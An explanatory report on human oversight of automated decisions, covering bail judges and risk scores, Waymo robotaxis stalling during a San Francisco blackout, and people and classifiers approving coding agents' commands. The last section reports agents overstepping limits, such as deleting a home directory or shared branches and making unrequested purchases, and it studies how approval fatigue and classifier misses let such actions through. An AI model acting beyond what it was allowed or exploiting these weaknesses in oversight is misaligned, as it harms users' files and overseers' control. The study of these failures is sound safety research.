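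The weaker judges also used facts outside the score differently. They were more reluctant than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

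They also required money bail less often, and were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. Some of their advantage may therefore come from changing how defendants behaved, which an algorithm that only predicts risk cannot do, rather than from better prediction.

The weaker judges reacted more to irrelevant events. In the four shifts after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' rate at its lowest two shifts after the case, down about 12 points. Across all the judges, the extra detentions did not measurably reduce misconduct, and the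 people detained were mainly non-white.

### Meehl and the broken leg

The dispute about formulas and experts predates computers in court. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having held a job. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares the score's predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists. The score was right about 86% of the men it classed as likely to keep their parole conditions and 51% of those it classed as likely to break them. The corresponding figures were 85% and 30% for one psychiatrist, and 80% and 51% for the other. Both psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" in difficult cases, whereas the score classified everyone.

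In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected this and other studies in a book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He concluded that a formula hardly ever predicts worse than an expert when both have the same information and there are only a few possible outcomes. In 2000 Grove, Zald and colleagues combined the research again in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. According to Recht, the formula was clearly better in 46% of their 136 comparisons, the two were about equal in 48%, and the expert was clearly better in fewer than 6%.

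Recht argues that formulas beat human judgement almost by definition once we judge predictions by their average accuracy. Suppose a group of defendants look identical in the data, and 15% of them would commit misconduct. Anyone who predicts "no misconduct" for all of them is right 85% of the time. A judge who predicts misconduct for a tenth of them, without any useful information, is right only 78% of the time. The judge can exceed 85% only by knowing something that distinguishes these defendants.

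Meehl gave an example of such knowledge. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor has a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that should ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs. Meehl accepted this but thought we should count how often people are right when they believe they have found such an exception.

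Overriding a formula's yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden. Suppose a formula is right in 85 cases out of 100, and two of its 15 mistakes are due to broken legs. Someone who overrides it only in those two cases raises the number of correct predictions to 87. If they also override it in ten cases that merely look unusual, and the formula was right in eight of those, the number falls to 81.

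Most of the bail judges seem to have been in the second position. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, and if most of those overrides had rested on decisive facts, most judges would have beaten the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could not count the true broken legs directly, so as an indirect test they built a program that imitated each group of judges using only the facts in the score. The weaker judges did worse than the program that imitated them, so whatever else they took into account made their decisions worse. The better judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they had found some real broken legs.

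Bail judges also have little chance to learn which unusual facts matter. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition include prompt and clear feedback. When a released defendant is arrested again, a different judge generally hears the new case, and a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether detention was necessary.

### A trial in Wisconsin

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to judges. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests in which a judge chose between demanding cash and releasing the defendant on a signed promise to return. In a randomly selected half of the cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and nine facts about criminal history.

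When shown the score, the judge agreed with its recommendation about 6 percentage points more often than without it, but still went against it in more than a quarter of cases. The judge's decisions were no more accurate with the score. Decisions based on the score alone would have required cash bail unnecessarily much more often than the judge's did. The same was true of decisions by Llama 3, an older language model from Meta, when the researchers gave it the same facts.

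Whether the judge or the score did better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues add up the two kinds as

*cost* = *share wrongly released* + *c* × *share wrongly asked for cash*

where *c* is the harm of an unnecessary demand for cash, relative to releasing someone who is then arrested again. The judge clearly did better than the score when *c* was at least 1.78. At lower values the data did not settle the matter, and at no value between 0.01 and 100 did the score clearly win.

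The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin researchers tested the system's actual recommendations, which also depend on the risk level at which it starts recommending cash bail. If that level is set too low, the recommendations can be bad even when the ranking is good. The studies also involved different judges, and a court with unusually good judges has less to gain from an algorithm. The Wisconsin results are provisional because they cover only about 40% of the trial's cases.

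### Blame as a reason to follow advice

A recommendation can change a judge's decision even when it gives the judge no new information. In June 2011, Kentucky's judges were already receiving risk scores when the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2024) found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the recommendation made lenient decisions about 50% more common in borderline cases, although the abstract of another version of the paper gives 30–40%.

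Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point out that the state had advised release if a released defendant committed a violent crime. Judges in areas with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often, so the gap between Black and white defendants with the same score grew.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. How often a judge overrides the algorithm therefore depends partly on who will take the blame, and pressure to avoid blame does not make the judge better at spotting the algorithm's mistakes.

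### When a person and an AI do better together

Bail is one example of a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

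The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

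Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it reject good advice and accept bad advice. This would also fit the bail judges, most of whom were worse than the algorithm at judging risk and did not know which of its recommendations to reject.

AI has improved greatly since those experiments, so the AI alone will now be better at many of the tasks they used. If the pattern still holds, leaving the final decision to a person will lower accuracy more often than it did then. However, in nearly all the experiments the person made the final decision in every case. Only three divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

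People may also need a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants received the correct answer after each case in only ten of them. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in those studies, particularly when the AI also explained its advice. Results were worse when the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. But the finding fits the bail judges, who get almost no feedback.

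### Hungry and sleepy judges

People often defend the use of algorithms in court by saying that a formula never gets tired or hungry. The most famous evidence for this argument is a 2011 study of 1,112 parole decisions in Israel by Shai Danziger and colleagues. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a meal break.

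Such a large effect would be astonishing if hunger or fatigue caused it. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon pointed out that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last before a break, and they succeed less often. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

In 2016 Andreas Glöckner found another explanation for at least part of the decline in granted requests during a session. Granting a request took about seven minutes and refusing one about five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end each session with short ones, which are mostly refusals. In his simulations, this scheduling produced a decline even though the judges never got tired.

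By contrast, Sultan Mehmood and colleagues reported in a later study, published in 2023, that Muslim judges in India and Pakistan acquitted more defendants during Ramadan, when they were fasting. Ramadan also encourages mercy, so this does not show that hunger makes judges lenient, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that hungry judges are harsh.

The evidence on sleep is no better. In 2017 Kyoungmin Cho and colleagues found that American federal judges gave sentences about 5% longer on the Monday after the clocks went forward, when people have usually lost sleep. Holger Spamann reanalysed the data the next year and found that the result depended on how the researchers had selected and transformed the data. From 2004 to 2016, a period the original study had not covered, sentences on those Mondays were shorter than usual on average.

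Tired judges may still miss things, since sleep loss clearly harms attention. The bail court sat day and night, but Angelova and colleagues adjusted for differences between shifts, so their results do not show whether judges did worse at night. The best evidence for using a formula in court is that judges treat similar defendants differently and let unrelated cases influence their decisions, even when they are rested.

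### Objections to the algorithm

A risk score can be accurate but predict the wrong thing. The bail algorithm predicts missed hearings and arrests, but an arrest is not proof of a crime, and many crimes never lead to one. The algorithm also leaves out the harm of detention, such as when people lose their jobs. Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges might simply care more about serious crimes than missed hearings. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. This answers the objection about weighting, but the problem of using arrests to measure crime remains.

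Arrest records also reflect where police patrol and whom they stop. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, a score based on past arrests will overstate their risk, and later arrests will appear to confirm it. Comparing judges with the algorithm does not solve this problem, because the study uses arrests to evaluate both. Angelova and colleagues found that about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did, and that the more accurate judges tended to be among them.

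Even if biased data were removed, people could still disagree about whether a risk score is fair. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in a Florida county. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of Black people and 23% of white people had been rated higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues then proved that a score generally cannot be fair in both ways if the groups' rearrest rates differ.

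An invented example shows why. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and 400 people in group A and 200 in group B will be rearrested. In both groups, the score flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| People who will not be rearrested | 600 | 800 |
| Share of those people wrongly flagged | 27% | 10% |

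A judge who was equally accurate for both groups would face the same problem, so it is not a reason to prefer judges. Either way, somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and that choice can be public if courts use a score.

Defendants may also feel entitled to a decision about themselves rather than about people like them. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that if 80% of a group reoffend, it does not follow that each member has an 80% chance of doing so. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to similar complaints in medicine that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience would be useless too. Likewise, judges generalise from past cases, but they can also give reasons for a decision and listen when the defendant's lawyer challenges those reasons.

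Secret scores are harder for defendants to challenge. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, as long as the score did not decide the sentence, even though the maker would not disclose how it weighed the facts. The points system in the bail study was simple enough for judges to work out by hand. The weaker part of that process was the human one, because a legal right to a human decision is worth little when the judge decides before a five-minute hearing and the defendant has little chance to reply.

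### Which overrides to keep

To minimize misconduct at a given release rate, the city should have followed the algorithm in most cases. It could not have let only the best 10% of judges override it, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably.

A court could instead require judges who override the score to name a fact it leaves out. Researchers could then compare results for each kind of reason, as Meehl proposed. In this city, an out-of-state address would probably have failed that test. Facts that passed could be added to the score so that every judge benefits from them. The comparison would have to include cases that went to other judges, because wrongly detaining a defendant leaves no evidence of the mistake.

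Angelova and colleagues also suggest regularly telling judges which released defendants went on to commit misconduct. This feedback alone could make judges harsher, since they would hear about every release that went wrong and never about an unnecessary detention. They would also need to hear about the defendants who came back to court as required, particularly those released against the algorithm's advice.

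## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: too many requests for human help

Software drives Waymo's robotaxis and refers the question to a person when it cannot settle on a safe action, whereas bail judges decide every case themselves and can consult an algorithm. Waymo's arrangement works only while people can answer quickly. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco produced so many requests at once that cars stood waiting in intersections, and some blocked ambulance and fire crews.

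### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

A substation fire caused the blackout. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic lights went out across roughly a third of the city.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, so every vehicle stops and then they take turns. Sometimes the car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. The assistant sends advice rather than steering the car, and the car then normally proceeds, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

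According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, which just over 800 of its cars entered between noon and 11 p.m. That is about two stoppages per car. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the whole city, so some reports were wrong to treat the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The company says its cars request confirmation "occasionally". If most of the stoppages were at dark signals, there was about one for every four or five crossings.

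Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble began. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars coped at first and that the problems grew towards evening. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said the problems started almost immediately. At 4 p.m. Waymo was still telling reporters that it was operating. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo stopped taking new passengers at 6 p.m., but the texts suggest that it did not tell the mayor straight away (Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, 2026).

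Stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Workers had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's response to incidents, admitted at the hearing that "we did not perform well".

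### How the queue grows

An example with invented numbers shows how a backlog like this builds up. Suppose 800 robotaxis share ten remote assistants and each request takes a minute to answer, so the team can handle ten a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request every four hours. Across the fleet, that is about 3.3 requests a minute, which keeps the assistants busy a third of the time.

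In a blackout each car sends one every 40 minutes, or 20 a minute for the fleet. The team answers ten of them, and the other ten join the queue. If *λ* is the number of requests per minute and *μ* the number the team can answer, a request sent *t* minutes after the surge begins has to wait

(*λ* − *μ*)*t* / *μ* minutes

With these numbers the wait equals *t*. A car that asks for help ten minutes into the blackout waits ten minutes, and one that asks after half an hour waits half an hour. Extra staff make a large difference:

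| Assistants | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 30 minutes |
| 15 | 150 | 10 minutes |
| 18 | 60 | 3 minutes |

The formula overstates the queue in a long surge, because a waiting car sends no more requests. If we allow for that, ten assistants would have about 210 cars waiting after half an hour. The queue would level off at 400 cars, but only because half of the fleet would then be standing still. If the power came back after half an hour, the team would need about another 30 minutes to catch up.

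A real queue could be worse because stationary cars block other cars, including other robotaxis, and an assistant needs longer to sort out a jam than a single intersection. Assistants under this pressure may also check each request less carefully.

### Why ordinary days give no warning

In ordinary traffic, requests are mostly independent. A delivery van blocking one car's lane is unrelated to a confusing junction across town. If requests in the invented example arrive independently, more than ten will come in the same minute only about once a day, and the team will soon catch up. A manager with a year of such records could reasonably conclude that ten assistants were plenty.

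A blackout gives every car the same problem at the same time. To keep up with the requests for help, the company would need more than 20 assistants, who would be idle for over 80% of an ordinary day. It could avoid some of that cost by training other staff to help in emergencies, but it would have to plan for events that affect all the cars at once rather than for the average day.

At the time of the hearing, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, for about 3,000 cars nationwide. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Myrna Melgar, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, called this support "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for disasters. Waymo did not add assistants fast enough on 20 December, although Jain said that it analyses demand in detail and can increase their number as needed.

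With 800 human drivers, each car would have had someone able to decide on the spot. Human drivers also got stuck in the gridlock that day, but a driver who is unsure at a dark signal can wave another car through, edge forward or pull over without asking anyone. One driver's confusion or tiredness also does not affect the others, whereas cars in a fleet run much the same software, so the same problem can affect many of them at once.

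### What the car does while it waits

A driverless car waiting for a person's consent may be stopped in the middle of a junction. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, discusses this problem in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Under the industry's scale of driving automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a reasonably safe state without human help. Smith writes that a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

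Smith also suggested causes other than a staff shortage. The cars may have rejected the assistants' advice, or Waymo may have prioritized requests poorly. In a jam, one particular car may have to move before any of the others can, so answering requests in order of arrival can waste the assistants' time. Other experts suspected that the power cut had disrupted mobile networks, disconnecting the cars from the assistants. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, and the company declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders cannot rule out the other causes.

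### Do robotaxis crash less than people?

Stopping when in doubt is meant to prevent crashes, and Waymo's crash record is good. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The study covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver up to January 2025. Waymo's crashes came from the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, the researchers used police-reported crashes per mile in the same areas and on the same types of road, and adjusted the injury figures for crashes not reported to the police.

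Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. More recently, the company has claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

Waymo employees did the 2025 study, although the crash reports are public. The human figures depend on the adjustment for unreported crashes, but the error in that adjustment would have to be enormous to explain a gap this large. The study provides much weaker evidence about deaths. Americans have about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death over the distance studied. The study also excludes freeways, which Waymo opened to passengers later.

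Raw crash counts are even less informative. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes in California by mid-November, but Waymo also runs by far the largest fleet. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling.

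The absence of drowsiness can explain only a small part of Waymo's safety advantage. Police attribute only 1% to 2% of American crashes to drowsiness, which is probably too low because they have no test for it. In 2018, researchers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety studied video of drivers' faces in the minutes before about 700 crashes and found signs of drowsiness in nearly 10%. The foundation later estimated the share for fatal crashes at about 18%. Even if robotaxis prevented all these crashes, most of the reduction would have to come from something else, such as constant attention or slower driving.

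The crash figures cover the cars operating with remote assistants, so they do not show how safe the cars would be without help. They also leave out harm from obstruction, such as harm to a patient whose ambulance is delayed by 40 minutes.

### Better software, more staff or proof of readiness

Waymo's first remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It updated the software to give cars information about regional power cuts and let them cross dark intersections "more decisively". The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, said the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been able to drive without human confirmation.

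In the invented example, halving the number of requests helps as much as doubling the staff, so Waymo's choice makes sense. Whether it is safe depends on how often the assistants had been stopping a car from making a mistake, a figure Waymo does not appear to have published. If the assistants nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, the check mostly added delay.

The update also covers only power cuts, while extra staff could help in any emergency. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup staff for catastrophic failures. Waymo told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, started ranking problems by urgency and arranged an open line to the city for large events. It would not say how many people it had added.

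Neither remedy would be enough in an earthquake that brought down the mobile network, because the cars couldn't reach the assistants. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. He and Cummings both want extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Koopman also suggested mock disaster drills with city officials. The most useful drill would cut the connection to the assistants and count how many cars got out of the traffic lanes by themselves.

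Regulators have asked for less than that. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes how California's Public Utilities Commission first had to press Waymo for the number of stoppages, which the company called a trade secret at a conference in January. A 2024 state law already required robotaxi companies to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026. It also lets those crews order robotaxis to keep out of an emergency area. Both rules would have helped on 20 December, but a firefighter who reached an operator within 30 seconds would still have had to wait for someone to move the car.

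### Crowds and floods in 2026

No blackout of similar size appears to have tested the new software since, but other events that affected many cars at once have caused trouble. Lurie complained to the state that Waymo's cars had made the gridlock on 4 July worse, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). City officials now think that robotaxis work well in normal conditions but fail in unusual ones, and they keep the cars away from large events, according to a summary of a Fast Company investigation in GSMinfo's Ukrainian article *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*.

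On 18 November 2026 heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars again stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service at about 11 a.m., after the first cars had stalled. In the spring, some of its cars had made the opposite mistake and driven into flooded roads in Texas. In response, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and tightened their weather limits. Stopping is less dangerous for a passenger than driving into floodwater, but a whole fleet that stops can block a city's traffic.

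A week before the flood, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had banned Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into construction zones. The ban will last until the company shows it has fixed the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that earlier fixes did not prevent the latest incidents. The department is demanding the kind of evidence Koopman asked for, but only about freeways and only after repeated failures.

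When forecasters predicted more storms the following week, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, after several days of talks with the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Suspending service avoids a queue of requests for human help, because parked cars don't send any. But this works only if the emergency is forecast. In an earthquake or a sudden power cut, hundreds of cars would already be on the road.

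## Coding agents: people and classifiers approving risky commands

A programmer working with a coding agent can receive hundreds of requests a day to approve commands, nearly all of them harmless. The requests come one at a time, whereas Waymo's remote assistants received too many at once. Several studies from 2026 examined how well people pick out the few harmful ones.

### What a coding agent does and why it asks

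A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write, test and change software. The user describes a task, and the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command. A program called the harness carries out the action on the user's computer and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. One session can involve hundreds of these steps. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor work like this.

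The agent has the same access to the computer as the user, so its mistakes can do a lot of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents that had misused files or could have done so. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but instead deleted the user's home directory, which that character stands for on the command line. Where the reports showed whether users got their files back, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

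Agents make some of these mistakes when they improvise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example based on the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Harnesses therefore ask for the user's consent before many actions, which protects the user only if they read the requests. Claude Code's users were accepting 93% of these requests when Anthropic introduced its alternative to them.

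### One dangerous command each

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

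Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a language model that compares an agent's action with what the user asked for and blocks it if it looks destructive, irreversible or directed at outside systems. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
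| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they were a poor backup for it, at least when they had to examine every request.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when the command appeared.

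Fatigue also cannot be the main reason the testers did poorly, because five out of six missed the command even early on. They may not have understood it, or they may not have read it because they expected it to be harmless like the others.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run longer without interruption. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Developers whose own files were at risk would probably be more careful, though nobody has measured how much.

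The experiment also gives no rate of false alarms, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. Anthropic had earlier measured false alarms for a previous version, running it on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. The same version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

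In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, so the 89% figure may not apply to cases like this.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose the mode themselves and may have used each for different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

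For routine requests, these objections are not enough to reverse the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The experiment provides much less evidence about an expert who carefully examines one important command. Anthropic wrote that auto mode, which uses the classifier, was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

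On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action, according to Anthropic.

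Users read a plan in ordinary language when they are already thinking about the task, whereas a request to approve a single command interrupts other work and may reveal little about the command's effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. Unclear requests of this kind contributed to 31 of their 290 reports. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking.

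The two rejection rates do not prove that people review plans well or that they approve commands carelessly. Many users probably reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, not because they have found a danger. A 3% rejection rate for commands would be about right if 3% of them were bad. The experiment is better evidence of careless approval because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. Still, the difference between the rates suggests that people will use their judgement if a request gives them enough information to assess it.

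### Rules written in advance

If people are bad at answering one request after another, they might do better deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

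One group decided on every action. For a second group, a language model had already allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven that overreached, for the group to decide. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

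| | Asked every time | Model screened first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreaching actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |

The rules protected people less because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant asked for approval of 199 of the 245 overreaching actions, and participants approved 133 of them. Of the rest, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions without interfering with the task, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

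That explains why the rules did not help, but not why this group did worse than people who had no rules. The most cautious participants may have chosen "never" and so had fewer requests to refuse, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because 60% of all overreaching actions in this group went ahead, counting those that the rules settled. Writing rules may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not ask for their reasons, and participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

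Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the 94 people from the original sample. A larger problem is that an action can go beyond the task and still be welcome. When asked about every action, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action lowers their approval rate from 40% to 32%. Another limitation is that no one's real money or messages were at stake.

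Yan's participants refused overreach far more often than Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, and each request came with a plain-language description of what the assistant would do, including the recipient or amount. Both may have helped, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

### What developers say they do

Developers describe their own reviewing more favourably than the experiments suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost half said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring"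 after many similar requests.

More than three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra access rights. Many also had fixed limits, with 62% saying they would never let an agent see sensitive data and 56% saying they would never give it full administrator rights. These rules are firmer than most of those in Yan's experiment. But they are only what people say they would do, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

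Deadlines made some developers stop reviewing. One described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and said, "I'm not going to read anything." This developer would test the result and release it if it worked. Others approved requests without much thought because they were in a hurry. The interviews cannot show how common this is, because Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through their own contacts and online communities.

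Their findings also point to a risk in designing software to learn from a user's past approvals. A person who has clicked "allow" 50 times may have been tired or in a hurry, and software that treats those clicks as a preference will keep approving commands just as carelessly.

### When asking less is safer

If reviewers get worse with every request, an unnecessary request has a cost even when the answer is obvious. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this idea into a model. Let *r* be the chance that a reviewer stops a dangerous action, *n* the number of requests so far and *C* the number that the reviewer can handle before tiring. Then

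*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

The reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first *C* requests. After that, *r*, the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, falls by 0.02 with each request until it reaches 0.2. If *C* is 25, *r* is 1 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.9 at the 30th request and 1 − 0.02 × 35 = 0.3 at the 60th. From the 65th request on, the reviewer stops one dangerous action in five on average.

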